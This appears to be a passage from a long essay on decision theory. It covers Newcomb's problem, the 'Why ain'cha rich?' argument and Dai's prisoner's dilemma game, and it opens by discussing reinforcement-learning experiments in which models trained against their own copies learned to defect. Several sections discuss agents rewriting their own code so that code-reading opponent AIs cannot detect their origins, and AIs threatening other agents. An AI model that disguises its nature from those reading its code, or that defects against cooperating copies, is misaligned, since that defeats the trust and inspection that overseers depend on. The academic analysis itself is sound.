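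A commenter noted that Kimi's average reward fell during training and thought the method must be badly broken. Others replied that this is normal in reinforcement learning when copies play each other, and that the trained model would score higher than the original against any fixed opponent. Both observations are accurate, but neither is a reason to think that CDT is correct. The method selects whatever scores best against the current mix of answers, which can make every copy worse off.

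Another commenter said that rewarding models for outdoing their peers will lead them to defect, and even to try to hurt each other. Schaffer's formula suggests that the claim about hurting each other is mostly wrong for groups of 16 answers. In a group that size, k is 1/15, so training would reinforce an attack that lowers an answer's own score only if it lowered the opponent's score by more than 15 times as much. In groups of two or three, training would reinforce defecting in H4. No such motive is needed to explain why Kimi defected, because defecting in a prisoner's dilemma raises an answer's own score.

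The prompts with T at 10 are a less clear test of decision theory. If all the copies could randomize, they would do best by cooperating about 56% of the time, averaging about 2.5 each instead of the 1 they would get if all cooperated. An agent that reasoned as if choosing for every copy would therefore want some of them to defect. The researchers discuss this problem for T at 4, where the best rate of cooperation is 75%, and note that a model may not be able to randomize reliably.

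The researchers also caution that they designed the experiment to make the effect observable with few resources. Companies are unlikely to train models on such obvious prisoner's dilemmas, the pressure towards CDT in ordinary training with several agents may be much weaker, and later training might easily undo its effect. When they put the same question to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each chose FDT all 100 times. More capable models have generally favoured CDT less, and a commenter who helped build the set of 130 questions thought this showed that companies were not yet doing much training of the relevant kind.

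A developer could also reward the pair's total score instead of each copy's own. If T is 2, two cooperators score 2 in total, a cooperator and a defector score 1, and two defectors score 0, so the training would favour cooperation. If T is 10, it would favour pairs in which exactly one copy defects.

One reader proposed letting whole groups compete. Several different models would each play against their own copies, and the models with the highest average scores would become more common. Defectors would still become more common within each group, but groups of cooperators would tend to replace groups of defectors. The reader asked whether there is any theoretical reason to expect one effect to be stronger. Only the first effect can occur in orthonormal's contest, because Omega draws every trio from a single population.

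## Does earning less than another agent show that an agent chose badly?

Selection and training spread whichever strategies score best against the current mix of players, so those strategies' success is weak evidence about whether the losers reasoned badly. Philosophers have mostly used Newcomb's problem, where the players aren't rivals, to debate whether earning less shows bad reasoning. Some think a theory must be wrong if it predictably leaves its followers poorer.

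Suppose that the predictor is right 90% of the time. An agent who takes only the opaque box then averages 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. An agent who takes both boxes averages 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000. These figures come from Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem* (2019). With them filled in, the argument that Price and Ahmed (2012), in *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’*, defended goes like this:

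1. In Newcomb's problem, agents who take one box average $900,000, and agents who take both average $101,000.
2. Everyone can see that this is so.
3. Taking one box therefore foreseeably does better than taking both.
4. CDT therefore commits its followers to the foreseeably worse option.

According to the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, a rational agent takes one box. The name comes from a taunt that one-boxers aim at two-boxers, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?"

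The argument can't assume that rational agents choose whatever has the highest average return. As Wells points out, that average counts the choice as evidence about what is in the opaque box, so an EDT agent maximizes it and a CDT agent refuses to. He therefore treats the argument as an inference to the best explanation. One-boxers end up richer, and the proposed explanation is that they follow the better theory.

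### Did the rich get a better offer?

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis explained the difference by saying that two-boxers never had any choice about the million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational." A typical one-boxer faces a full box and takes $1,000,000 when she could have taken $1,001,000, while a typical two-boxer faces an empty box and takes $1,000 when he could have taken nothing. Lewis took his moral from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who had written in 1978 that a good enough predictor can make irrationality profitable by rewarding it in advance.

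Lewis wanted one-boxers to accept this moral too, but he concluded that they don't have to, and he called the result a standoff. He imagined a predictor who leaves a million for whichever choice EDT counts as irrational. Once she announces this policy, that choice becomes strong evidence of a million, so EDT counts it as rational, which contradicts the setup. An EDT agent therefore can never know while choosing, as a two-boxer can, that the option it considers irrational is the one with the riches.

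The 2012 blog post *Poor one-boxers* comes close to reversing the taunt anyway. It describes someone who cares only about what she can spend today. Each morning she receives $1,000 if she took both boxes the day before, and $100 if she took one. She then faces a small Newcomb problem, with $10 in the transparent box and either $100 or nothing in the opaque one. An EDT agent takes one box every day and usually has $200 to spend, while a CDT agent takes both and usually has $1,010. The two-boxers could now taunt the one-boxers, but this would be unfair, because they take both boxes for the extra $10 and don't care, when they choose, about the $1,000 they will receive the next day as a result.

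A later argument for the standoff starts from a condition both sides can accept. Comparing two agents' earnings is fair only if their circumstances are the same except for their decisions and whatever their decisions make a difference to. For a CDT agent, making a difference means causing. The choice doesn't cause the box to be full or empty, so one-boxers and two-boxers face different circumstances and the comparison is unfair. For an EDT agent, a choice makes a difference to whatever it is evidence about, including the contents of the box, so the comparison is fair. The taunt therefore refutes CDT only for someone who has already rejected the causal account of making a difference.

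Sympathy for the poorer agent doesn't settle the dispute either. *Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) is a short play about two professors, one of whom, Professor Causey, keeps touching electrical outlets that predict who will touch them. If an outlet predicts a touch, it gives him a shock for touching it and a worse one for not touching it. If it predicts no touch, it plays him a pleasant tune for touching it and does nothing otherwise. Touching is better in both cases, so he touches every outlet, as predicted, and gets a shock each time, while people who walk past don't.

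Professor Evidentia wants to shock a visitor with a stun gun, for the visitor's own good. Last week, a reliable device gave the visitor twenty shocks if it predicted that Evidentia would hold back. When the visitor tries to tell her whether this happened, Evidentia puts her fingers in her ears. Both professors look absurd, yet their problems have the same structure, and hardly any decision theorist thinks both are wrong. Elga suspects that our intuitions about at least one of the professors mislead us, and thinks a full defence of either theory has to explain how.

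In *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, Ahmed (2019) calls Lewis's reply the "opportunity defence" and raises an objection to it from the debate on free will. The objection builds on a kind of example that Harry Frankfurt introduced in 1969. In one such example, Black wants Jones to vote for a particular candidate and has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain. The chip detects a pattern that always comes before a decision to vote the other way. If the pattern appears, Black will step in and make Jones vote for Black's candidate. The pattern never appears, and Jones votes for that candidate by himself. Many philosophers say that Jones had no opportunity to vote otherwise, even though Black never stepped in.

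Ahmed turns this into a Newcomb problem. One button pays Jones $1,000, and the other pays nothing. If the chip detects a pattern that always comes before pressing the second button, Black adds $1,000,000 whichever button Jones presses. Jones presses the first button and gets $1,000. Black's arrangement ruled out pressing the second button without getting the million, in the same way that it ruled out the other vote. But Jones was free to press the second button, so Ahmed concludes that he had an opportunity to get the million. A two-boxer can resist this by saying that Jones had an opportunity to vote the other way in the original example, so the objection is a problem only for two-boxers who accept the usual verdict about Frankfurt's examples.

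### Wells's test of equal opportunity

Wells supports Lewis's reply with a case in which hardly anyone would find the taunt convincing. The boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but an observer has put the million in the opaque box only if you have blue eyes. Every month, blue-eyed Blue takes one box and gets $1,000,000, while green-eyed Green takes both and gets $1,000. Blue is richer, but leaves $1,000 behind each month. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem works from a brain scan, and leaves the million for people with a neural property that one-boxers tend to have, Wells says that this property plays the same role as blue eyes.

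Wells accepts that earnings can reflect rationality. Suppose that a fair coin has decided whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 bill. Someone who takes the box for free gains $1,000 on average, and someone who insists on paying $3,000 for it loses $2,000 on average. Here the poorer person did choose badly, because both had an equal opportunity to succeed. By equal opportunity, Wells means that people don't differ systematically in their circumstances. A circumstance is a complete account of how the things an agent cares about do and don't depend causally on what it does now.

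Wells then designed a problem that meets this standard and still divides the two theories. In his Newcomb Coin Toss, the coin decides what is in the box, as before. A predictor then predicts whether the agent will buy the box or take it for free. She turns a light on if the box contains the check and she predicted "free", and off if it contains the bill and she predicted "buy". Otherwise, she tosses a coin to set the light. The agent can look at the light before deciding, or pay $2,000 to decide without looking.

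Suppose that the agent looks and the light is on. If the predictor predicted "buy", the box must contain the check, because with the bill inside she would have turned the light off. Buying is therefore evidence of a certain gain of $3,000. If she predicted "free", there is still a one-third chance of the bill. With a perfect predictor, an EDT agent compares these values:

| Light | Value of buying | Value of taking the box for free |
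|---|---|---|
| On | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

An EDT agent that looks will buy the box whatever it sees. Before looking, it can foresee this and expects buying to lose $2,000 on average. So it pays the $2,000 fee instead of looking, takes the box for free, and averages a $1,000 loss. A CDT agent looks at the light and takes the box for free, since buying always costs $3,000 more, and it averages a $1,000 gain. Both agents faced the same odds on the coin toss, so Wells concludes that the EDT agent is poorer because it chose badly.

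An EDT agent also avoids information in a version of Newcomb's problem where it can look inside the opaque box before choosing. If it looked, it would take both boxes whatever it saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. With a 90% reliable predictor, it would therefore pay up to $799,000 not to look. At any lower fee, it still ends up richer on average than a CDT agent, so this case doesn't turn the taunt against EDT.

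One defence of EDT is that its followers lose in the Newcomb Coin Toss only because they can't commit themselves in advance. If they could, they would look at the light and take the box for free. Wells replies that CDT agents can't commit themselves either, so this limitation can't explain why EDT agents do worse. The reply is good, but it doesn't affect logical decision theories. An updateless agent would also look and take the box for free, because no policy changes what the coin put in the box and every purchase wastes $3,000.

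### Whether the agents faced the same situation

Frank Arntzenius tried to reverse the taunt in 2008 with a series of baseball games, of which the Yankees win 90%. Before each game you must bet on one team. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. A perfect predictor first tells you whether you will win your bet. If you hear that you will win, betting on the Red Sox means winning $2 instead of $1, and if you hear that you will lose, it means losing $1 instead of $2. EDT therefore recommends the Red Sox every time, which loses an average of 70 cents a game. Arntzenius said that CDT recommends the Yankees every time, which gains an average of 70 cents.

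Price and Ahmed objected that the example is subtly incoherent and averages over the wrong population. Wells agrees that it fails. Red Sox bettors earn more than Yankees bettors both among people who have heard that they will win and among people who have heard that they will lose. Yankees bettors are ahead overall only because they more often hear that they will win. Wells also shows that a CDT agent who knows how it reasons can't count on always betting on the Yankees. After it hears that it will lose, expecting to make either bet gives it a reason to make the other.

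Ahmed returned to the question of fair comparison in his reply to Wells, *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020). He denied that Wells had described a decision problem in which Wells's main claim is true. He argued that the example could describe any of four problems, and that in each one EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's, though usually with better opportunities. He also described another case in which both groups have the same opportunities and CDT's followers end up worse off.

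According to Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, the reply assumes that the two agents are in different situations when they decide whether to pay the fee. Each knows which theory it will follow later, so the EDT agent expects to buy the box if it looks, while the CDT agent expects to take it for free. Weatherson answers that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where the CDT agent expects the opaque box to be empty and the EDT agent expects it to be full. If different expectations about one's own choices make a comparison unfair, the original taunt is unfair too. Ahmed might try to distinguish expectations about a later choice from expectations about the present one, but he would need to explain why only the first kind matters.

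### Weatherson's coin-and-signal game

Weatherson also designed a game that avoids this dispute. A fair coin lands, and only the player sees it. The player then announces "Up" or "Down", and a demon guesses how the coin landed. The demon wants to guess correctly. It has already predicted, almost perfectly, what the player would announce after heads and after tails. If the player's plan is to announce the same thing either way, or if the announcement surprises the demon, it guesses by tossing a coin of its own. The player's payoffs, which Weatherson gives as utilities, are these:

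| Coin | Announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads | Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails | Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails | Down | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone should announce "Up", since it pays at least 40 and "Down" pays nothing. The demon knows this, so only the player's plan for tails is in doubt.

Suppose the coin lands tails. If the demon predicted "Up" after tails, it will guess at random, so "Up" is worth 34 on average and "Down" is worth 22. If it predicted "Down" after tails, it will take "Up" as a sign of heads and "Down" as a sign of tails, so "Up" is worth 40 and "Down" is worth 44. An EDT agent expects the demon to have predicted correctly, so it compares 34 with 44 and announces "Down".

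Neither announcement is better against both predictions, and causal decision theorists disagree about such cases. Weatherson uses a theory by J. Dmitri Gallow, which compares how much better each option could do than the other. "Up" is better by 12 if the demon predicted "Up", and "Down" is better by only 4 if it predicted "Down", so an agent who follows Gallow's theory announces "Up". Some other causal theories give the same answer as EDT. Others allow either announcement, or make the answer depend on what the agent initially expects to do.

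The EDT agent's announcements reveal to the demon how the coin landed. The agent gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42. Gallow's agent always announces "Up", so the demon learns nothing about the coin, and all four results in the "Up" rows are equally likely. This agent averages (40 + 400 + 40 + 28)/4 = 127. Anyone who thinks the richer agent in Newcomb's problem has the better theory should therefore prefer Gallow's theory to EDT.

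If the 400 is replaced with a smaller positive number x, Gallow's agent averages (108 + x)/4, which is below 42 when x is below 60. If x is 50, for example, it averages 39.5 and the EDT agent is richer. But neither agent has changed what it does. x matters only after heads, when both announce "Up", and they choose differently only after tails.

According to Weatherson, both theories assess a choice by what can still follow from it, whereas comparing the agents' average earnings shows which theory it would have been best to adopt at the start. Which theory that is can depend on payoffs that are no longer possible when the agents disagree. He concludes that a defender of EDT can't coherently use the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument, and suspects that neither can a defender of any other theory that assesses choices only by what can still follow. He doesn't intend the game as an argument for Gallow's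 theory, whose followers end up poorer than EDT's in Newcomb's problem. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) also denies that EDT's followers are vindicated by their riches, arguing that their success does not generalize.

Weatherson leaves open whether defenders of theories that don't assess choices in this way, such as the one Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares defended in 2020, can use the argument. He thinks those theories face other objections, especially in cases where a usually reliable predictor is known to have made a mistake.

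Weatherson's own game shows why updateless agents might be an exception. An updateless agent would choose a whole plan before seeing the coin. Always announcing "Up" averages (108 + x)/4, announcing "Up" only after heads averages 42, and the other two plans average 14 and 11. The agent would therefore always announce "Up" when x is above 60, and announce it only after heads when x is below 60. It would do as well as the richer of Weatherson's two agents for any x, because it takes x into account when choosing its plan.

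### Turning the argument on cooperators

Followers of logical decision theories have the most at stake in this argument. Schwarz describes defenders of FDT as judging whether a pattern of behaviour is rational by how good it is for the agent. If they taunt two-boxers for ending up poorer, they need an answer for the cases where their own agents end up poorer.

Lewis argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner. The match is exact when the payoffs are 6, 5, 1 and 0. Each player gets 1 point by defecting, whatever the other player does, and another 5 points if the other player cooperates. The sure point corresponds to the money in the transparent box, and the 5 points correspond to the million.

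Consider Alice and Bob again. Among the same kind of TDT neighbours, Alice, who follows TDT, gets 5 points in each match, and Bob, the CDT mutant, gets 6. A CDT theorist could now argue as follows:

1. Bob is foreseeably richer than Alice.
2. Their neighbours behave in the same way, so Alice and Bob have the same opportunities.
3. The best explanation of Bob's extra point is that he chooses better.

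By Wells's standard, the second step seems correct. He takes an agent's circumstances to be facts about what the agent's act would cause. Alice would get 6 if she defected, because her act would not cause her neighbour to defect, and 5 if she cooperated. The same is true of Bob. Nobody has scanned their brains or rewarded one of them in advance, so neither has the advantage that Blue has over Green.

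Some of the other comparisons in Dai's games are also fair by this standard. In a large mixed population with p = 0.9, cooperators and defectors meet the same mix of opponents, so their averages of 4.5 and 5.5 come from equal opportunities. In the three-player game, a CDT entrant and a TDT entrant would both meet only cooperators, so it is fair to compare their payoffs of 6 and 5. It is not fair to compare the CDT entrant's 6 with the 2.5 for Omega's two AIs, because the AIs sometimes meet a defector and the entrant never does.

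Comparing whole populations doesn't meet Wells's standard. Everyone in a population of TDT agents gets 5, and everyone in a population of CDT agents gets 1. But a CDT theorist will say that the TDT agents were lucky in their neighbours, because each of them could choose between 5 and 6, while each CDT agent could choose only between 0 and 1. If we use the standard, we have to set aside the comparison that favours cooperating and keep the one that favours defecting.

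In his 2016 discussion of a tournament between 99 agents following a logical decision theory and one following CDT, Yudkowsky denied that earning less than another agent shows that an agent chose badly. He compared the tournament to a case in which a $20 bill is lying in the street. Two days ago, Omega bombed an orphanage if the output of the logical agent's algorithm is to pick up the bill. The logical agent leaves it there. A CDT agent then picks it up and laughs at the logical agent for passing up the money. The CDT agent thinks that both had the same opportunity, because Omega has already gone. But taking the money would mean a bombed orphanage only for the logical agent.

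Alice can say much the same about her neighbours. They run her procedure, so if it led her to defect, it would lead them to defect too. The two ways of counting opportunities give these results:

| Agent | Options with everything the act doesn't cause held fixed | Options if copies and predictions vary with the agent's procedure |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxer facing a full box | $1,000,000 or $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
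| Two-boxer facing an empty box | $0 or $1,000 | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Alice | 5 or 6 | 5 or 1 |
| Bob | 5 or 6 | 5 or 6 |

In each row, the first figure is for taking one box or cooperating. The last column assumes that the predictor is never wrong. In the middle column, the one-boxer and the two-boxer had different opportunities. Alice and Bob had the same opportunities as each other, and Alice wasted hers. In the last column, the one-boxer and the two-boxer had the same opportunities, and the two-boxer wasted his. Alice and Bob had different opportunities there, and both did their best.

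Alice's defence is therefore the same as the two-boxer's. Both admit to being poorer and say that the richer agent had better options. Dai noticed the similarity in the 2009 discussion of his game, when he asked why TDT should lead to "stupid winners" and then wondered whether he sounded like a two-boxer asking why one-boxers keep winning.

Yudkowsky compared the CDT entrant to a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it, which may beat the TDT agents without being smarter. But he added that he had to be careful with this argument, because a piece of cardboard labeled "only take box B" does better than a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem, and he does count that result against CDT.

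Using the argument in one case and rejecting it in the other is consistent as long as the agent counts opportunities in the same way both times. According to Schwarz's *Why ain'cha rich?*, the main difficulty with all such arguments is deciding when agents have the same opportunities. If a host serves CDT's followers a five-star menu and EDT's followers rotten meat or stale bread, the better dinner is no evidence for CDT, because the guests didn't face the same choice. Schwarz counts two choices as the same only if everything relevant outside the agent's control is the same, while Ahmed goes by what the agents know. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, defenders of FDT treat an agent who sees a million and an agent who sees no million as facing the same choice. Schwarz says that neither he, Ahmed, nor FDT's defenders can justify their way of counting without assuming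 the theory they are defending.

The two defences differ in one respect that favours the two-boxer. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor treated the agents differently by filling one agent's box and leaving the other's empty. Omega also treats agents differently in the orphanage story. But everyone in Dai's population treats Alice and Bob alike, so it sounds odd to call the game unfair. Yudkowsky admits that the tournament seems, in some sense, like a natural situation in which a CDT agent could earn more.

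There is still evidence that Alice scores one point less than Bob because her choice is tied to her neighbours' choices. If we replaced the neighbours with simple programs that always cooperate, Alice would have nothing to lose by defecting, so she would defect and get 6, as Bob does. We could instead keep the neighbours and change Alice's algorithm slightly, so that she no longer treated her choice as tied to theirs. Yudkowsky calls such an agent LDT-Prime and says that it would do as well as the CDT agent in the tournament and better in other problems like Newcomb's.

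A CDT theorist can accept all this and answer that the connection doesn't make Alice lose anything. Her neighbours will cooperate whatever she does, and she loses the point only because she reasons as if they might not. Ruth may be right to blame Alice for that, but she can't show it by citing Bob's extra point. Ruth first has to explain why Alice should hold her neighbours' moves fixed when they run the same procedure she does.

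## Which kind of agent should one send to play in one's place?

Ruth could set that dispute aside and ask the more practical question of what kind of agent to send to play in her place. In Dai's three-player game, a CDT entrant gets 6 and a TDT entrant gets 5, so she should send the CDT agent. Dai claimed that a designer who follows TDT should do the same. Omega shows the entrant's code to its two AIs before they choose, so the designer's choice causally affects their moves, and the designer should send the CDT agent under either theory.

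Dai also considered a TDT agent that has to play the game itself but can rewrite its own code first. Omega's AIs can't rewrite themselves, so they would not be making the same decision as the agent. Dai argued that the agent would turn itself into one that defects if the stakes were high enough.

### Why a theory should recommend itself

A decision theory is reflectively consistent if an agent that follows it, and can rewrite itself, has no reason to switch to another theory. CDT is not reflectively consistent. Suppose a CDT agent hears on Monday that a predictor will scan it on Tuesday, fill the boxes for Newcomb's problem, and be right 99% of the time. If the agent rewrites itself on Monday to take one box, the scan will detect the change, and the agent can expect $990,000. If it stays as it is, it can expect $11,000, so by CDT's own standard it should rewrite itself.

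Defenders of TDT count it against CDT that CDT agents would want to rewrite themselves, so the same objection would apply to TDT if its agents wanted to do so too. But Yudkowsky had claimed only that TDT is reflectively consistent for the class of problems where an agent's payoff depends on what it decides and not on the algorithm it uses to decide. He first replied to Dai that the game is outside this class.

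That seems right. A CDT entrant gets 6 by defecting, while a TDT entrant that defected would get only 1, because the AIs would reach the same decision. But the reply defends TDT by weakening the claim made for it. Dai answered that a CDT agent expecting Newcomb's problem will at least rewrite itself and collect the million. It would seem worse if a TDT agent expecting Dai's game kept its code and settled for 5.

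Yudkowsky also doubted that a TDT agent could achieve anything by rewriting itself. It is supposed to reach the same answer whenever it considers a problem, so any reason to turn itself into a defector should already be a reason to defect. Dai replied that rewriting hides the agent's origins. The AIs read its code, so they can treat a TDT agent that plans to defect differently from a CDT agent. Once it has rewritten itself, they can't tell it from a CDT agent.

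### Threatening the designer

Yudkowsky's second reply was that the AIs might threaten to defect against any CDT entrant. Choosing which agent to submit then becomes a game between the designer and the AIs. In each cell below, the first figure is the entrant's payoff and the second is each AI's average payoff.

| Designer sends | AIs cooperate with any entrant | AIs defect if the entrant follows CDT |
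|---|---|---|
| A TDT agent | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
| A CDT agent | 6 and 2.5 | 1 and 1 |

There are two equilibria. In one, the designer sends a CDT agent and the AIs accept it. In the other, the AIs' threat deters the designer from doing so, and the designer sends a TDT agent. Dai asked how anyone could choose between them. Game theorists usually distrust equilibria like the second, because once the CDT agent had arrived, each AI would lose 1.5 points by carrying out the threat. A designer who expects the AIs to do whatever earns them the most points at that stage will ignore the threat.

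Dai tried to rule out the threat by having Omega create the AIs after the designer had finished, with beliefs that included the entrant's code but no mention of a designer. Yudkowsky answered that the AIs might infer that a designer existed. Another commenter argued similarly that if TDT agents can turn themselves into CDT agents, anything that looks like a CDT agent becomes suspect.

Dai thought that the threat would not be believable if Omega mostly picked players who had always followed CDT, but did not know how to make this precise. One simple way is to let c be the share of players who start with TDT and would rewrite themselves if they could get away with it, while the rest have always followed CDT. If the AIs cooperate with everyone, all the players arrive as CDT agents and the AIs average 2.5. If the players know that the AIs will defect against CDT agents, the TDT players keep their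 code. The AIs then get 5 with those players and 1 with the rest, an average of 1 + 4c. The threat is worth making when c is above 3/8, so "mostly" has to mean more than five players in eight. For mutants like Bob, c is zero, and the threat only lowers the AIs' average from 2.5 to 1.

### If every designer thinks of it

The third reply began with a question. If the sensible thing is always to send a CDT agent, Yudkowsky asked, how did two TDT agents get into the game? In Dai's story, Omega put them there. Suppose instead that three designers each send one agent. The agents can read one another's code but, as before, don't know which opponent they have drawn. A designer then gets these payoffs:

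| The other two entrants | Send a CDT agent | Send a TDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both TDT | 6 | 5 |
| One TDT, one CDT | 1 | 2.5 |
| Both CDT | 1 | 1 |

Each designer wants to be the only one who sends a CDT agent. If exactly one of the other two designers sends one, it is better to send a TDT agent and average 2.5 than to send a second CDT agent, whose defection would bring everyone down to 1. This resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. Each hopes the other will swerve, and both crash if neither does.

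If the designers choose independently, then in one equilibrium each sends a CDT agent a quarter of the time and averages about 3.8. If they reason alike and know it, they compare 5 for everyone with 1 for everyone, and all send TDT agents. Yudkowsky's reply therefore works in the second case, but only because the designers' choices are linked. He suggested that people designing AIs in distant parts of the universe may already be in this position, since many of them will have gone through the same argument. That is hard to check, and it doesn't help in the original game, where two entrants are already fixed.

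### Who moves first when both can predict?

Dai's designer sends a CDT agent after predicting how the AIs will respond to it, but the AIs could just as well make a threat after predicting how the designer will respond. Each side wants to treat its own choice as fixed and the other's as a response to it. Timing doesn't settle whose choice should be treated as fixed, because either side may work out the other's choice before it is made. Yudkowsky thought the main gap in his theory was that it didn't explain how to settle this.

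Dai proposed that the order of moves depends on who can simulate whom. If A can simulate B but B can't simulate A, then B in effect moves first. B can choose expecting A to respond, while A has to take B's choice as given. Oddly, this means an agent can be worse off for having more computing power.

Vladimir Slepnev described a game in 2011 where this happens, and the LessWrong contributor Gram_Stone discussed it in *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human doesn't know the details of UDT but has heard that the agent is an excellent predictor, so she writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, since any higher number would leave it with nothing.

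The predictor doesn't have to be perfect. Gram_Stone also considered a version where the numbers can add up to at most 3. A player who asks for $1 always gets it, while a player who asks for $2 gets it if the opponent has predicted this and asks for only $1. Asking for $2 is therefore better on average if the opponent predicts correctly more than half the time.

Good prediction helps in some games and hurts in others. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who can foresee the opponent's move always wins, and commenters on Dai's game also pointed to war, where it helps to know the enemy's plans. Prediction hurts in games like chicken, where a player gains if others know that player can't be persuaded. One of Gram_Stone's readers observed that a rock on the accelerator would do very well at chicken.

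Another reader asked why the UDT agent couldn't turn itself into something that always writes 9. It could, but the human could be just as stubborn, and then neither would get anything. If both sides see the advantage of committing first, they may race to do so before either has thought about what the other is doing. A commenter on Dai's game imagined a driver who throws his steering wheel out of the car and then sees that the other driver has already thrown out his.

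Yudkowsky thought that if both players want to move first, probably neither will. He also suggested that agents should respond to offers but not to most threats, since giving in to threats encourages people to make them. In Slepnev's game, an agent known to write 5 no matter what gives the human no reason to write more than 5. But if she writes 9 anyway, the agent gets nothing when it could have had a dollar. The AIs that punish CDT entrants run the same risk. Yudkowsky said he would not try any of this in real life based on what he understood at the time.

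Dai worried that better prediction could also destroy cooperation. Suppose two agents with similar reasoning play a prisoner's dilemma, and the second can simulate the first exactly. After the simulation, the second agent knows the first one's move, so it can no longer treat its own choice as evidence about that move, and it defects. The first agent expects this and defects too, so both get 1. With less computing power, they might have cooperated and got 5 each.

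### Gauthier's cooperators

The philosopher David Gauthier had asked a similar question about people in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He was answering the Foole in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, who sees no reason to keep an agreement when breaking it would benefit him more. Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always does what is best for himself, given what others are doing. A constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, as long as the result is nearly fair and efficient, and otherwise behaves like a straightforward maximizer.

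If nobody could detect anyone's disposition, the straightforward maximizer would do better, because he could exploit the cooperators. If everyone could see dispositions perfectly, the constrained maximizer would do better, because people would cooperate with her and not with him. Gauthier thought that real people are "translucent", meaning that others can tell what they are like "not with certainty, but as more than mere guesswork".

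Suppose that a share p of the population are constrained maximizers. Let m be the chance that two of them recognize each other and cooperate, and let e be the chance that a straightforward maximizer who meets one of them exploits her. In every other case both players defect. A constrained maximizer then expects

P + pm(R − P) − (1 − p)e(P − S),

and a straightforward maximizer expects

P + pe(T − P).

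The first is larger when

m/e > (T − P)/(R − P) + (1 − p)(P − S) / (p(R − P)).

With payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0 and p = 0.9, the right-hand side is 1.25 + 0.03, or about 1.28. Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, quotes Gauthier's condition, which is the same except that Gauthier sets the value of being exploited at 0 and of exploiting someone at 1. On that scale, mutual defection in the running example is worth 1/6 and mutual cooperation is worth 5/6, so the right-hand side is again about 1.28.

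| m | e | m/e | Constrained maximizer expects | Straightforward maximizer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 4.23 | 1.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 3.12 | 2.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 2.76 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.50 | 5.50 |

The last row is Dai's large population, where nobody can tell who is who, so a cooperator cooperates with everyone and m equals e. The right-hand side of the condition is above 1 whenever T > R, so constrained maximization fails if m equals e. Gauthier asked what one person gains from each disposition among the same neighbours, which is a same-seat comparison. A TDT agent doesn't need to recognize anyone, because it compares whole policies.

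Recognition is still needed even when a large share of agents are cooperators. The right-hand side is 1.5 when p is 0.5, and it never falls below 1.25. Gauthier once argued that a constrained maximizer does better if she has any chance at all of making and keeping agreements. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) points out that this overlooks the cost of being exploited, and adds that people must also share knowledge of how good everyone is at detecting dispositions.

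The economist Binmore (2006) was more dismissive in *Why do people cooperate?* He wrote that game theorists call this sort of reliance on visible dispositions the Transparent Disposition Fallacy, and that newspapers show that people deceive each other successfully. This is a good reason to expect e to be well above zero, but Gauthier's condition allows for some deception. It requires only that cooperators find each other somewhat more reliably than defectors fool them.

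In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) argued that Gauthier's reasoning suits a single person joining a population whose members just follow rules. If two rational people are both choosing their dispositions, he argued, they will both choose constrained maximization only under very demanding assumptions. Similarly, one designer facing Omega's fixed AIs has a simple choice, while three designers facing each other have a game of their own to solve.

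### Good dispositions and bad acts

Gauthier concluded that if a disposition is the best one to have, it is rational to act on it. Derek Parfit argued against this in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001), where he imagines being on a desert island with someone who keeps threatening to set off a bomb in order to enslave him. Neither man can hide what he is like. Parfit's best option is to become someone who ignores threats, and he does. Then, in a momentary lapse, the other man threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. Gauthier's early view implies that it is rational for Parfit to refuse and die.

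Gauthier accepted this at first. He later said that acting on a disposition is rational only if one still has reason to think that acquiring it made one's life go better. Parfit replied that ignoring threats might have saved his life the year before, in which case keeping the coconut would still be rational on the revised view. Gauthier could say instead that the disposition must be benefiting the agent at the time of acting. But that would undermine his case for keeping promises, because being trustworthy helps people when they are making agreements and may be a burden when they have to keep them.

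According to Parfit, it can be rational to acquire a disposition and irrational to act on it. His clearest example comes from Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but that doesn't make it rational to burn his own manuscripts while under its influence.

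Parfit's distinction somewhat weakens the objection to TDT from Dai's game, since a designer may have good reason to send a CDT agent even if that agent's reasoning is mistaken. But anyone who defends TDT this way must also let CDT theorists say that, in Newcomb's problem, it may be rational to turn oneself into a one-boxer before the scan and still irrational not to take the extra $1,000 afterwards. Yudkowsky wouldn't want to use the distinction, because TDT is meant to give the same answer before and after the scan.

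### Programs that read each other

A person who has benefited from looking trustworthy can still change their mind, but a program follows its code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that conditional strategies, such as cooperating only if the other player will, therefore make more sense for someone designing an agent than for someone playing the game.

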